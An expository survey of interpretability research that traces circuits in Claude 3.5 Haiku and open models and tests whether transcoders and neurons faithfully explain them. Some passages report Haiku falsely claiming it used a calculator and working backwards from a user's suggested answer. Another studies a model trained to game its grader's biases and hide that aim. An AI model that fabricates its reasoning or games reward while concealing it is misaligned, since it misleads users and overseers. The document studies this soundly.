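Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with "95". Ameisen and colleagues found that it works out the last digit and the rough size of the answer in parallel. Leaving out a path of intermediate precision, the graph contains these steps:

| Path | Features for the two numbers | Combining feature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit | Ends in 6; ends in 9 | A number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |
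| Rough size | Near 30; near 59 | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | The sum is near 92 |

Of the numbers ending in 5, the closest to 92 is 95, and both paths activate features for that sum.

The combining features resemble entries in a memorised addition table. They are necessary because a feature adds up its inputs before applying its threshold. Suppose a feature for "the sum is 5" took the two numbers directly as input, and its total was 1 for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. The totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four inputs, so they must also add up to 2. At least one of them must then be 1 or more, so the feature would be active on at least one wrong sum. A feature for a single pair of digits avoids this problem.

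To test the graph, Ameisen and colleagues set groups of features to the negative of their normal values. Suppressing "ends in 6" weakened the whole last-digit path but left the rough-size path mostly intact, and Haiku answered 98. When they suppressed "ends in 9", Haiku answered 91. Adding the remaining digit to itself would explain the first answer, since 9 + 9 = 18, but not the second, since 6 + 6 = 12 would give 92.

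In both interventions, the last digit changed while the tens digit stayed the same, which supports the separation of the two paths. The results don't support a simple rule for predicting the new last digit. There was little reason to expect one, because reversing a feature isn't the same as removing it.

The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in many other kinds of text, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so volume 36 was published in 1995 (1959 + 36). When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998. This is good evidence that Haiku reuses part of its addition circuit, although the researchers don't know how it recognises that a citation calls for addition.

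Ameisen and colleagues found the same structure in their 18-layer model. They note that Nikankin and colleagues, who studied neurons, had described addition in language models as a "bag of heuristics", a set of rough rules that together give the right answer. In the rival account, numbers lie along a helix, and the model also calculates several properties of the sum separately. If that account is right, the table entries are partly an artifact of the transcoder.

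### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Given the opening line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

Lindsey and colleagues traced the rhyming word "rabbit" back to the line break before the second line, where features for the sound of "grab it" activate features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features later help produce the word itself. They also promote "like" in the middle of the line, through features for comparisons. The researchers had expected the model to leave the choice of rhyme until the last word, which is possible for a model that produces one token at a time.

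Suppressing "rabbit" at the line break produced lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit", in which the middle of the line also changed. In another test, the researchers suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a "green" feature from another poem, intervening on one token at a time. This affected the final word only when done at the line break. They also injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and Haiku ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time.

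The 70% result shows that a word represented at the line break can control how the next line ends, but it doesn't show that Haiku normally represents one there. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either Haiku doesn't always plan, or the transcoder lacks features for some planned words.

### Looking for the plan in other models

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* counts a model as planning only if its representation of a future word both causes it to produce that word later (forward planning) and shapes the words leading up to it (backward planning). If an early representation of a rhyme word causes the model to end a line with that word but doesn't affect the rest of the line, the model meets only the first condition.

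In the simplest case, a model prepares a single word in advance. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model should write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". Among five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was correct. Features for the future noun were active before the model wrote the article. Setting them to zero made a correct "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five often corrected a wrong article, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Neither change had much effect where the correct article was "a", which the models tend to choose by default.

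Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found a similar effect in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They steered the models by adding, at the question mark, the average difference in activations between questions with one answer and questions with another, rather than by using learned features. Steering from "eye" towards "heart", for example, makes the models write "a" more often and "an" less often. Preparing a word or so ahead is evidently widespread.

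The evidence on couplets is more mixed. The Qwen3 models usually wrote most of the second line before attending back to the end of the first line for the rhyme. In the larger models, which normally rhyme correctly about 60% of the time, changing the rhyme features at the end of the first line produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the resulting lines did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original lines did. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* concludes that the models plan forward but show little backward planning.

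Maar and colleagues found more signs of backward planning. They gave each model the second lines it had written, without the first lines or the last words, and had it fill in the missing word. All 23 models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. When steering had changed the rhyme during writing, the models chose the new rhyme about as often. The two studies may disagree partly because the Qwen3 test kept steering towards the new rhyme during the comparison, which could hide a small contribution from the words in the lines.

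Maar and colleagues' test also doesn't show how far ahead a model prepares, since the few words before the gap may be enough. In Gemma 2 9B, two attention heads passed on much of the rhyme information, and they mostly affected words towards the end of the line. Some Qwen3 14B circuits likewise contain a feature for "night" shortly before the model writes "in the night", which is planning over a phrase rather than a whole line.

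In Haiku, the plan for the rhyme was at the line break. To test whether it is also there in open models, Maar and colleagues steered the activations at that token, while Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, and Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, replaced them with activations from a poem with a different rhyme.

| Work | Models | Effect of the change on the rhyme |
|---|---|---|
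| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Pronounced only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B |
| Ma and Rui | Qwen3 up to 32 billion, Llama 3 up to 70 billion, Gemma 3 up to 27 billion | New rhyme in up to 63% of lines in Gemma 3 27B, almost never in the others |
| Jacopin | Gemma 2 2B | New rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, against 4 without the change |

Size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the effect is present in a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters and absent from a Llama model with 70 billion. A model can also encode the coming rhyme at the line break without relying on it much. Ma and Rui trained simple classifiers that could predict the rhyme from the activations at the line break in the largest Qwen3 and Llama models, but changing those activations had almost no effect on the rhyme. These models get the rhyme from the last word of the first line.

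Around layer 30 of Gemma 3 27B, the influence moves from that word to the line break, and five attention heads account for most of the transfer. The 63% figure comes from only five pairs of prompts, with rates from 40% to 90%.

Jacopin also tried to repeat the Haiku experiment with features from open cross-layer transcoders. In Gemma 2 2B, injecting a word at the line break made that word the first of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but did not redirect the rhyme. Jacopin had no attribution graphs for these transcoders and had to choose features by the words they promote, so the chosen features may not correspond to Haiku's planning features. Replacing all the activations at the line break avoids this problem, but Jacopin could run that test on only one small model.

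### One circuit for several languages

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three graphs, features that respond to several languages represent the idea of smallness, the idea of an opposite and the answer "large". Separate features track the language of the prompt and help to select the right word. Each part could be changed without disturbing the others:

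| Features suppressed | Features added | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite | Synonym | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Small | Hot | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Language of the prompt | Another language | The opposite of "small" in the other language |

The "synonym" and "hot" features came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese. The synonym swap changed the answer only when features were set to about four times their natural strength. The circuits were less alike in detail than they look in the diagrams. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs.

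In a broader test, the researchers measured how many features were active on both a paragraph and its translation. The overlap was highest in the middle layers and larger in Haiku than in a smaller model. English still has a special role in Haiku, because the shared "large" features promote English words more directly than words in other languages.

That raises the possibility that the shared features are English ones. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, with English making up between 20% and 90% of the text, and scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the five languages. A feature active in only one language scores 0, one active equally in two scores 0.43, and one active equally in all five scores 1.

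In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output, regardless of how much of the training data was in English. A model trained only on the other four languages showed the same pattern, so shared features don't depend on English. The pattern also appeared in Llama 3.2 1B, which other researchers had trained, but not in models with only four layers.

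These scores describe when features are active. To test what the features cause, Harrasse and colleagues set one language's features to zero in the late layers and added another language's features. Words in the new language then ranked much higher, but making the correct word the top choice usually took further changes or a search for the right intervention strength. Evidence from several models therefore supports shared middle layers. The evidence for a clean switch between languages is stronger in Haiku, but it comes from a few short prompts.

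### Known names and "can't answer"

When asked which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, Haiku replies that it can't find a record of him. The graph suggests that this is its default response. Some features are active in almost any conversation with a user. They activate "can't answer" features, which "unknown name" features strengthen. When the question is about Michael Jordan, "known answer" features suppress both the "can't answer" and "unknown name" features, and Haiku says "Basketball".

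When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features on the Batkin question, Haiku named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan question, Haiku sometimes gave replies such as "Hypothetical". But activating "unknown name" features on the Jordan question was not enough to make Haiku decline to answer. Many of the interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activations, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

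The circuit may explain why Haiku wrongly attributed a famous deep-learning paper to Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, apparently because Haiku recognised his name even though it could not correctly name his papers. Suppressing these features strongly enough made Haiku decline to answer. This is a single example, but Ferrando and colleagues had already used sparse autoencoders to find features for known and unknown names that affect whether a model answers.

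Haiku can also fail to refuse because a concept becomes active too late. Given a prompt to join the first letters of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and explain how to make the result, Haiku wrote "BOMB", began to answer and refused only in the next sentence. In the graph, features for the separate letters build the word directly, with no earlier step that represents a bomb. Activating a "make a bomb" feature on the finished word could make Haiku refuse at once, while activating general features for the word "bomb" raised the probability of refusal to at most 6%.

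### Explanations that don't match the computation

Language models often write out their reasoning before answering. Lindsey and colleagues compared this written reasoning with the graphs for three maths problems. The first problem required the square root of 0.64, and the graph shows Haiku computing the square root of 64, as its text implied.

The second problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't calculate directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had no access to one. The graph shows no sign of a real calculation, although the error nodes could contain one.

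In the third, Haiku needed the same cosine, which it then had to multiply by 5, but the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The graph shows Haiku dividing the user's 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it then presented as the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved its answer away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, Haiku's working consistently led to the new one. On the square-root problem, misleading suggestions didn't change the final result.

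This is fairly strong evidence that Haiku worked backwards from the suggested answer on this problem. But the graph doesn't show why it attended to the suggestion. The researchers also designed the problems with a clear guess about what they would find, so the experiment doesn't show that the method could detect such reasoning if they hadn't already suspected it.

Haiku also incorrectly described how it does arithmetic. After answering 36 + 59, it said that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens, but the graph for this longer conversation contains the same last-digit and rough-size features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and learns to add by a separate process.

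A related experiment used a model that other researchers had trained to seek high scores from the system grading its answers and to hide this aim. Features for the grading system's known biases were active in all 100 test conversations, but in only one of the same 100 texts without the conversation format. One of the biases favoured poems that end with a verse about the task. Suppressing the features reduced the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%.

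The bias features mattered less when the model showed another of its biases, recommending chocolate as a soup ingredient. Most of the influence came from ordinary recipe features, probably because training had directly rewarded this particular habit. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". Here too, the researchers knew the hidden aim in advance.

### What other groups have reproduced

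Lindsey and colleagues report in *The Circuits Research Landscape* that several groups have reproduced many of the original findings with open tools. The groups' graphs were generally sensible but had gaps and parts nobody could interpret. Most of the models they studied were small, and the mechanisms were often less interesting than those found in Haiku.

The backward reasoning from a suggested answer is harder to check. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters struggle with tasks this complex, so researchers could not study the behaviour in them. Larger open models might show it, but few have transcoders.

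## Checking traced circuits against the original model

An attribution graph shows the steps the replacement model takes, but the original model may reach the same output by different steps. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares this to sorting, where many algorithms produce the same sorted list and you can't tell from the list which one was used.

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output while computing it in a different way. SAEs avoid this problem because they describe only what a vector contains. A transcoder that uses the same mechanism as the MLP is called mechanistically faithful. To test for this, researchers make the same change in the original model and in the one with transcoders, then compare the effects.

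### Right output, wrong mechanism

Olah trained a transcoder to imitate a layer that turns each number in a list into its absolute value. Two features per number are enough, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the transcoder normally learns them. Then Olah made a single input, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that activates for this input and produces the whole output by itself. This lowers the sparsity penalty, since one feature is active instead of three, but the original layer doesn't treat that input differently from any other.

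The mistake shows only when the input changes. Suppose the extra feature has the activation ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes that value to each of the first three outputs. Its output is correct on the repeated input. If x₂ rises to 1.1, the original layer returns 1, 1.1 and 1, but the feature returns 1.1 for all three, because it wrongly makes the first and third outputs depend on x₂.

One possible remedy, which Olah calls Jacobian matching, is to penalise the transcoder during training when its outputs respond differently from the original's to small changes in the input. This removed the memorised feature in this example, but left some of the others slightly distorted. The work is preliminary, and Olah doubts that a perfect match would be desirable in a real model, because superposition blurs how its neurons respond.

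### Changing a feature that writes to many layers

Testing a graph from a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) takes some care, because one feature can write at many layers. In the original model, a later MLP's output may result from an earlier MLP's output.

Suppose a "Copenhagen" feature writes one unit at layer 1 and another at layer 2, and the original model's second MLP writes its unit only because it reads the first. Removing the feature should lower the total from 2 to 0. Subtracting one unit at layer 1 is enough, because the second MLP then stops writing its own. If a researcher also subtracts one unit at layer 2, the total falls to −1 because the intervention removes the second unit twice. This excess can become large over many layers.

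Ameisen and colleagues avoid double counting with a procedure called constrained patching:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs and attention patterns.
2. Choose a new activation for the feature and a range of layers.
3. For each layer in the range, multiply the change in activation by the direction the feature writes there, and add the result to the recorded MLP output.
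4. Hold the MLPs in the range at these values and let later MLPs run normally, with the attention patterns still fixed.

In the example, step 4 holds the second MLP at its recorded output minus one unit, so the total is 0.

The drawback is that MLPs inside the range can't respond to the change. In the "DAG" graph, the "Analytics" features affect the answer mainly through acronym features at layer 13 and above. Those acronym features can respond if the range ends before layer 13, but a range that covers them blocks the effect the researchers want to measure. Iterative patching instead recalculates the features inside the range, but errors can cascade and the intervention becomes less precise.

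Some of a graph's predictions are almost certain to pass this test. Suppose feature A activates B, B activates C, and C raises the logit of a token. Suppressing A will almost automatically lower B, because the graph and the intervention use the same fixed directions and attention patterns. The responses of C and the token's logit are the informative part of the test.

Setting features to zero often has too little effect to change the answer, so Ameisen and colleagues usually set them to the negative of their original values. They suspect that their interventions capture each mechanism only partially. One reason is that constrained patching doesn't directly change what a feature writes to layers beyond the patched range. If an intervention reaches only half of a signal, changing the activation from 4 to −4 instead of 0 would roughly compensate. But activations are never negative in normal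 use, so this can also push the model into states that ordinary text doesn't produce. Some groups need an even larger change. In the "DAG" graph, a group with a single feature, for the letter A in second place, barely affected the answer at −1 times its normal value but did affect it at −5 times.

### How well graphs predict interventions

In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time. A feature's influence score best predicted the effect on the model's output, followed by its direct edge to the output and then its activation.

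They also ablated each feature and compared the resulting changes in later features with its influence on them. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the pairs had the same order on both measures. Influence is therefore a useful guide to which links are worth testing. But it has no sign, so the comparison ignores whether the later feature rose or fell. The nearly automatic direct effects probably also raised the correlation.

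A stricter test made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared the effects on their activations. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures are consistent with each other, because two vectors of length one with a cosine similarity of 0.8 have a squared difference of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.4.

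The discrepancies compounded over later layers. The direction of the predicted change became gradually less accurate, while its size could become very wrong. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this happens because the local replacement model keeps the rescaling at each layer fixed, whereas the original model recalculates it. Larger CLTs rebuild MLP outputs more accurately, but they were no more faithful in this test and perhaps slightly less so. Per-layer transcoders predicted the direction about as accurately as CLTs, and their errors were smaller after one layer but grew somewhat faster.

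The many successful interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku were much coarser tests, which helps explain why they seem to conflict with these results. The researchers typically changed whole supernodes and checked whether other supernodes and the output moved in the expected direction. They also tried several layer ranges and used the one with the largest effect, which makes a positive result more likely even if the explanation is wrong. A good control is to choose settings for random features in the same way, as Birardi and Paulo did.

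### Skipped steps

A transcoder has to match the original model's activations after every layer, which limits how far its mechanism can diverge from the model's. Olah notes that two sorting programs would probably have to be the same if their memory matched after every step. The limit is looser for a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), because an early feature can write to a later layer's output without using the computation in the layers between.

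*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) demonstrates this in a hand-built toy model. The model takes four yes-or-no inputs, a, b, c and d, and outputs yes only if a differs from b and c differs from d. The first layer checks each pair, and the second layer combines the results.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, it reproduced both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. Four of its first-layer features each detected one of the four inputs whose answer is yes, and added that answer directly to the second layer's output. In effect, the CLT replaced a two-step calculation with a lookup table. If someone erased the first layer's results before the second layer read them, the original model could no longer answer yes, but the CLT predicts that it still would. Per-layer transcoders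 trained on the same model kept both steps.

The CLT penalty encourages such shortcuts because it penalizes one feature that writes to several layers less than separate features that each write to one. Using the crosscoder penalty instead would remove this difference. But a lookup table is unusually easy to learn for a toy model with 16 inputs, and may be harder to learn for real language models.

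The evidence from real models is preliminary. In GPT-2, the CLT's first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas per-layer transcoders trained in the same way had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions to the most likely next token came from features in the CLT's first two layers. With per-layer transcoders, the contributions were spread fairly evenly across layers. Neither result proves that the CLTs skip steps, since early concepts may persist into later layers.

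The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different explanations of the same answer. Gemma has memorised the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell" from the MIT License, a standard software licence. The per-layer graph for "sell" combines features for forms of that word with general features for lists of present-tense verbs. In the CLT graph, the word comes almost directly from features of the early tokens, which suggests pure memorisation.

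The general verb features were active on 11 of 20 other prompts with such lists and on none of 20 control prompts. Steering them negatively changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence that Gemma could not have memorised. This is good evidence that these features, which had no counterpart in the CLT, can affect the original model, but weaker evidence that Gemma needs them to recite the real licence. The transcoders came from different research groups, so differences in training may explain part of the disagreement between them.

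A more direct test is to block the later layer from reading what the earlier one wrote. The behaviour should survive if both layers add to the same feature independently, and fail if the later layer builds on the earlier one's result.

### A circuit that was already known

Researchers can also check a CLT by applying it to a behaviour that has already been explained by other means. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". Earlier work by Michael Hanna and colleagues had found neurons in GPT-2 small that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones.

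Goodfire trained a CLT with about 590,000 features, traced the 1711 prompt, and selected the features with the strongest edges to likely answers. It then varied the starting year and calculated how much each feature would directly raise or lower the logit of every possible final year.

Many of the features promoted large numbers, as expected, but they depended on the starting year in a different way from the neurons:

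| Starting years on which the feature acts | Final years it promotes |
|---|---|
| Nearly all | Above 12, especially above 60 |
| 6 to 14 | About 10 to 30 |
| 11 only | Around 11 |
| Below 27 | Low years, the opposite of what the task needs |

The feature in the first row would promote 62 even when the war started in 1790. The features in the next two rows look more like special cases than a general comparison. Another influential feature promoted even-numbered years after odd-numbered ones. In ordinary text, it was active just before the second half of contrasting pairs such as "pros and cons".

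The CLT found relevant features without the original study's laborious experiments, but its account was less tidy. This may be partly because Goodfire chose features from a single prompt, while the earlier study combined many prompts. Features that look narrow or wrong on their own could also add up to a correct comparison. Goodfire compared direct contributions to the logits and didn't test the features by intervening on GPT-2, so the differences don't show that the CLT is unfaithful.

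*Sparse Transformer* (2026) used a test model whose true features are known and found that transcoders recovered them more accurately than SAEs. The directions that transcoder features write had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the true ones, compared with 0.47 for SAEs. The paper's explanation is that a transcoder has to reproduce what the MLP does, while an SAE can rebuild a vector from directions that the model doesn't use. Even at 0.71, the transcoder directions still differ considerably from the true ones on average.

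### Whether a substitute can explain the original

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object more generally that comparing outputs cannot show that one mechanism is unfaithful to another if both give the same outputs in every test, even if the readable parts of one correspond to nothing in the other. They liken the replacement model to a model organism in biology. Results from a laboratory mouse apply to people only if the two are alike in the relevant respects, and the same is true of a CLT and the model it imitates.

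This is a convincing argument against relying on matching outputs. But Ameisen and colleagues also say that matching outputs don't guarantee the same mechanism, which is why they compare responses to interventions. Šekrst and Geld accept that such tests, including the swap of "Texas" for "California" features in Haiku, provide partly independent evidence. If the CLT had seriously misrepresented the computation, its predictions would tend to fail in the original model. The evidence is only partly independent because the CLT supplied the features that the researchers changed. Even so, the tests make the explanation falsifiable, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, consider a requirement for explanations of neural networks.

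Another response is to divide up the model's own weights instead of using a substitute. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits each weight matrix into simple parts that each read one direction and write another. These parts and a remainder term add up to the original matrix. Training favours splits in which any given input needs only a few parts. It also searches for the most damaging ways to remove the supposedly unnecessary parts, and penalises any resulting change in the output. This tests the explanation much more severely than ablating a few chosen features does, but so far Bushnaq and colleagues have applied the method only to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

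## Tracing circuits through neurons instead of learned features

A transcoder can reproduce an MLP's output through steps the MLP doesn't take. Tracing the MLP's own neurons avoids this problem, because the MLP's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions, apart from any constant offset. A graph that includes all the neurons needs no error nodes for the MLPs. Its units don't depend on a random seed or a sparsity penalty, and changing a unit changes the original model directly. Researchers gave up these advantages because most neurons seemed uninterpretable and circuits built from them seemed far too large. In 2026, several groups disputed both points.

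The neurons in most current models also differ from the simple ReLU kind. A gated neuron reads the stream x along two directions, g and u, and multiplies the results:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. If the first reading is 3 and the second is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If the second is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron writes the negative of its direction. A gated neuron can therefore have two functions, one for each sign of its activation, and recent work usually counts the two signs separately.

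### A circuit of 200 neurons

Marks and colleagues needed thousands of neurons to account for half of a model's performance on choosing singular or plural verbs. Arora and colleagues revisited this task with Llama 3.1 8B and changed two things.

First, they changed what counted as a neuron. Earlier comparisons had used the entries of the MLP's output vector, which the MLP produces by projecting its neurons' activations back down to the size of the residual stream. The model doesn't apply a nonlinear function to each of those entries separately, so little in training pushes concepts to align with individual entries. Circuits made of the MLP's neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output entries.

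Second, they replaced averaged gradients with relevance patching (RelP), which needs one backward pass instead of ten. RelP fixes the attention patterns, the rescaling factors and the nonlinear part of SiLU at the values they take on the prompt. The model then only adds and multiplies by constants, except that each gated neuron still multiplies two values that depend on the input. An ordinary gradient counts this product twice. For 3 × 2, it credits 6 to each factor, or 12 in total. RelP halves both credits so that they add up to 6. A neuron's score is the change in its activation between the singular and plural prompts, multiplied by the slope of the preferred verb's lead with respect to that activation in this simplified model.

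When all but about 200 neurons were held at their averages, the model still preferred the right verb about as strongly as before. When only those 200 were held at their averages, the preference almost vanished. Circuits of SAE features on the MLP outputs were no smaller for the same performance, even though they could include error nodes.

RelP uses its simplified model only to select the neurons, and the tests run on the original model. But the task is narrow, and a list of neurons is not yet an explanation. When Arora and colleagues kept only the strongest connections among the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% of full performance, far more than anyone can read. Like transcoder graphs, these neuron graphs leave the attention patterns unexplained.

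### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

To see whether neurons could also reveal reasoning steps, Arora and colleagues traced the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. RelP returned 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful automated descriptions and sorted them into six groups, which matched the groups of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some neurons fit their groups only loosely, such as one in the "Dallas" group that responds mainly to Houston and one in the "say Austin" group described as promoting words that end in "un".

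They then multiplied each group's activations by a number between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer to one that fit the group's label. Suppressing "Texas", for example, made the model name the capital of another state. The "state" group had no such effect. Choosing the multiplier separately for each group makes success easier, but it doesn't explain why the new answers matched the labels.

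A single neuron gave a cleaner result. According to its automated description, it is active on the word "is" in statements about state capitals. By varying its activation between zero and twice its normal value, Arora and colleagues could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state (from "Austin" to "Texas", for example) on most of their 50 questions. The model had evidently inferred the state from the city, and this neuron helped it get from the state to the capital.

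### Removing the weakest activations

A small circuit for one task doesn't show how many neurons a model needs on ordinary text. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Goodfire, studies this question in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

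Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every token raised the loss 2.9% above the intact model's. So most of what these neurons contribute comes from their strongest activations, roughly the top and bottom 3% of each neuron's range.

The 92.2% figure covers only the neurons in the chosen experts. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that the test kept 320 of those 4,096 neurons and left untouched a shared expert, which runs on every token. Counting the shared expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together was more efficient, and keeping 12% of them limited the rise in loss to 2.9%.

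inneratom-ai, a pseudonymous group of critics, also measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same limit. In Gemma 3, the necessary share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needs still rose about twentyfold. The number rose in the other families too:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token |
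|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

For comparison, Zhuo and colleagues' cross-layer transcoder for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model used 360 features per token, but left 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. The neuron counts mean that a complete account of even one token would be very long, even if each neuron were easy to understand.

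The critics also question how selective the neurons in mixture-of-experts models are. In two such models, the experts' neurons looked unusually selective, but only on the tokens that the router sends them. Sorting the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity therefore came from the sorting. The group has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

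### Predicting a neuron from its description

Tigges and colleagues also asked whether a short description can capture what a neuron does. They traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote the descriptions, which the researchers tested in three ways:

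- **Detection:** a judge model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. As with labels of learned features, random text makes this an easy test.
- **Simulation:** the judge predicted the neuron's activation token by token where the neuron is strongly active. Ablating the neuron does some damage to the model's predictions, and the simulated activations undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. If ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and at most 0.008 of that was recoverable, a score of 73% would mean recovering about 0.006.
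- **Writing text:** a model used the description to write passages that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Simulation is the most informative of the three because a description scores well only if it predicts the activations that affect the model's output. But it evaluates one neuron at a time and leaves out weak activations, which may matter more when combined.

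### What a neuron writes

A neuron can seem polysemantic because researchers look only at what activates it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) also examined what neurons contribute to the output. In their example, a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active in a question about a password-cracking tool and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but the tool is called John the Ripper, and the neuron promotes "John" in both cases. The name doesn't appear in the automated description of what activates the neuron.

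In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This means that a neuron's effect is usually simpler than the list of texts that activate it, and the effect is what matters for tracing its influence on later layers. It doesn't mean that 99% of neurons respond to a single concept, since the "John" neuron passes the test while responding to unrelated topics.

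Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This seems to conflict with the crosscoder features whose directions drifted from layer to layer, but the two findings may be compatible. A concept's direction can shift as new neurons add to it, even if the old direction would keep its meaning in later layers. Cho and colleagues had likewise found that most of the change in feature directions happens in the earliest layers.

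Facts were spread more widely, so making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons. Because those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, a researcher could interpret the parts of such a circuit even though no single neuron contains the fact.

### Whether researchers misread superposition

Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and co-wrote the Qwen study, drew a much broader conclusion in October 2026. The essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that the early evidence for superposition in neurons was a mistake. It begins with InceptionV1, an old image-recognition model with a famous neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to the news report *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

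Cammarata and Chris Olah had also found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this as a sign that the network was storing the feature in a combination of neurons for later layers to read. Cammarata has since concluded that no later neuron reads the combination, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

The two accounts differ on what should happen when a network runs short of neurons. Under superposition, it should combine unrelated concepts that rarely occur together. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the small ones had neurons for broader concepts instead, such as one neuron for many kinds of car. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none in the original model to 99–100% in a model with a better architecture but the same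 size and training data.

Cammarata proposes that a neuron in a language model starts with one pattern and grows into neighbouring ones during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". An observer who saw only the first and last patterns would call the neuron polysemantic. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neurons, counting the two signs separately, have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as "one thing".

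That second choice is the weak point, because a determined observer can connect almost any two concepts after the fact, and a V shape is a rather general link between cats and cars. A fairer test would have judges look for links in both real neurons and randomly combined concepts, without knowing which are which. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study of the 90% figure.

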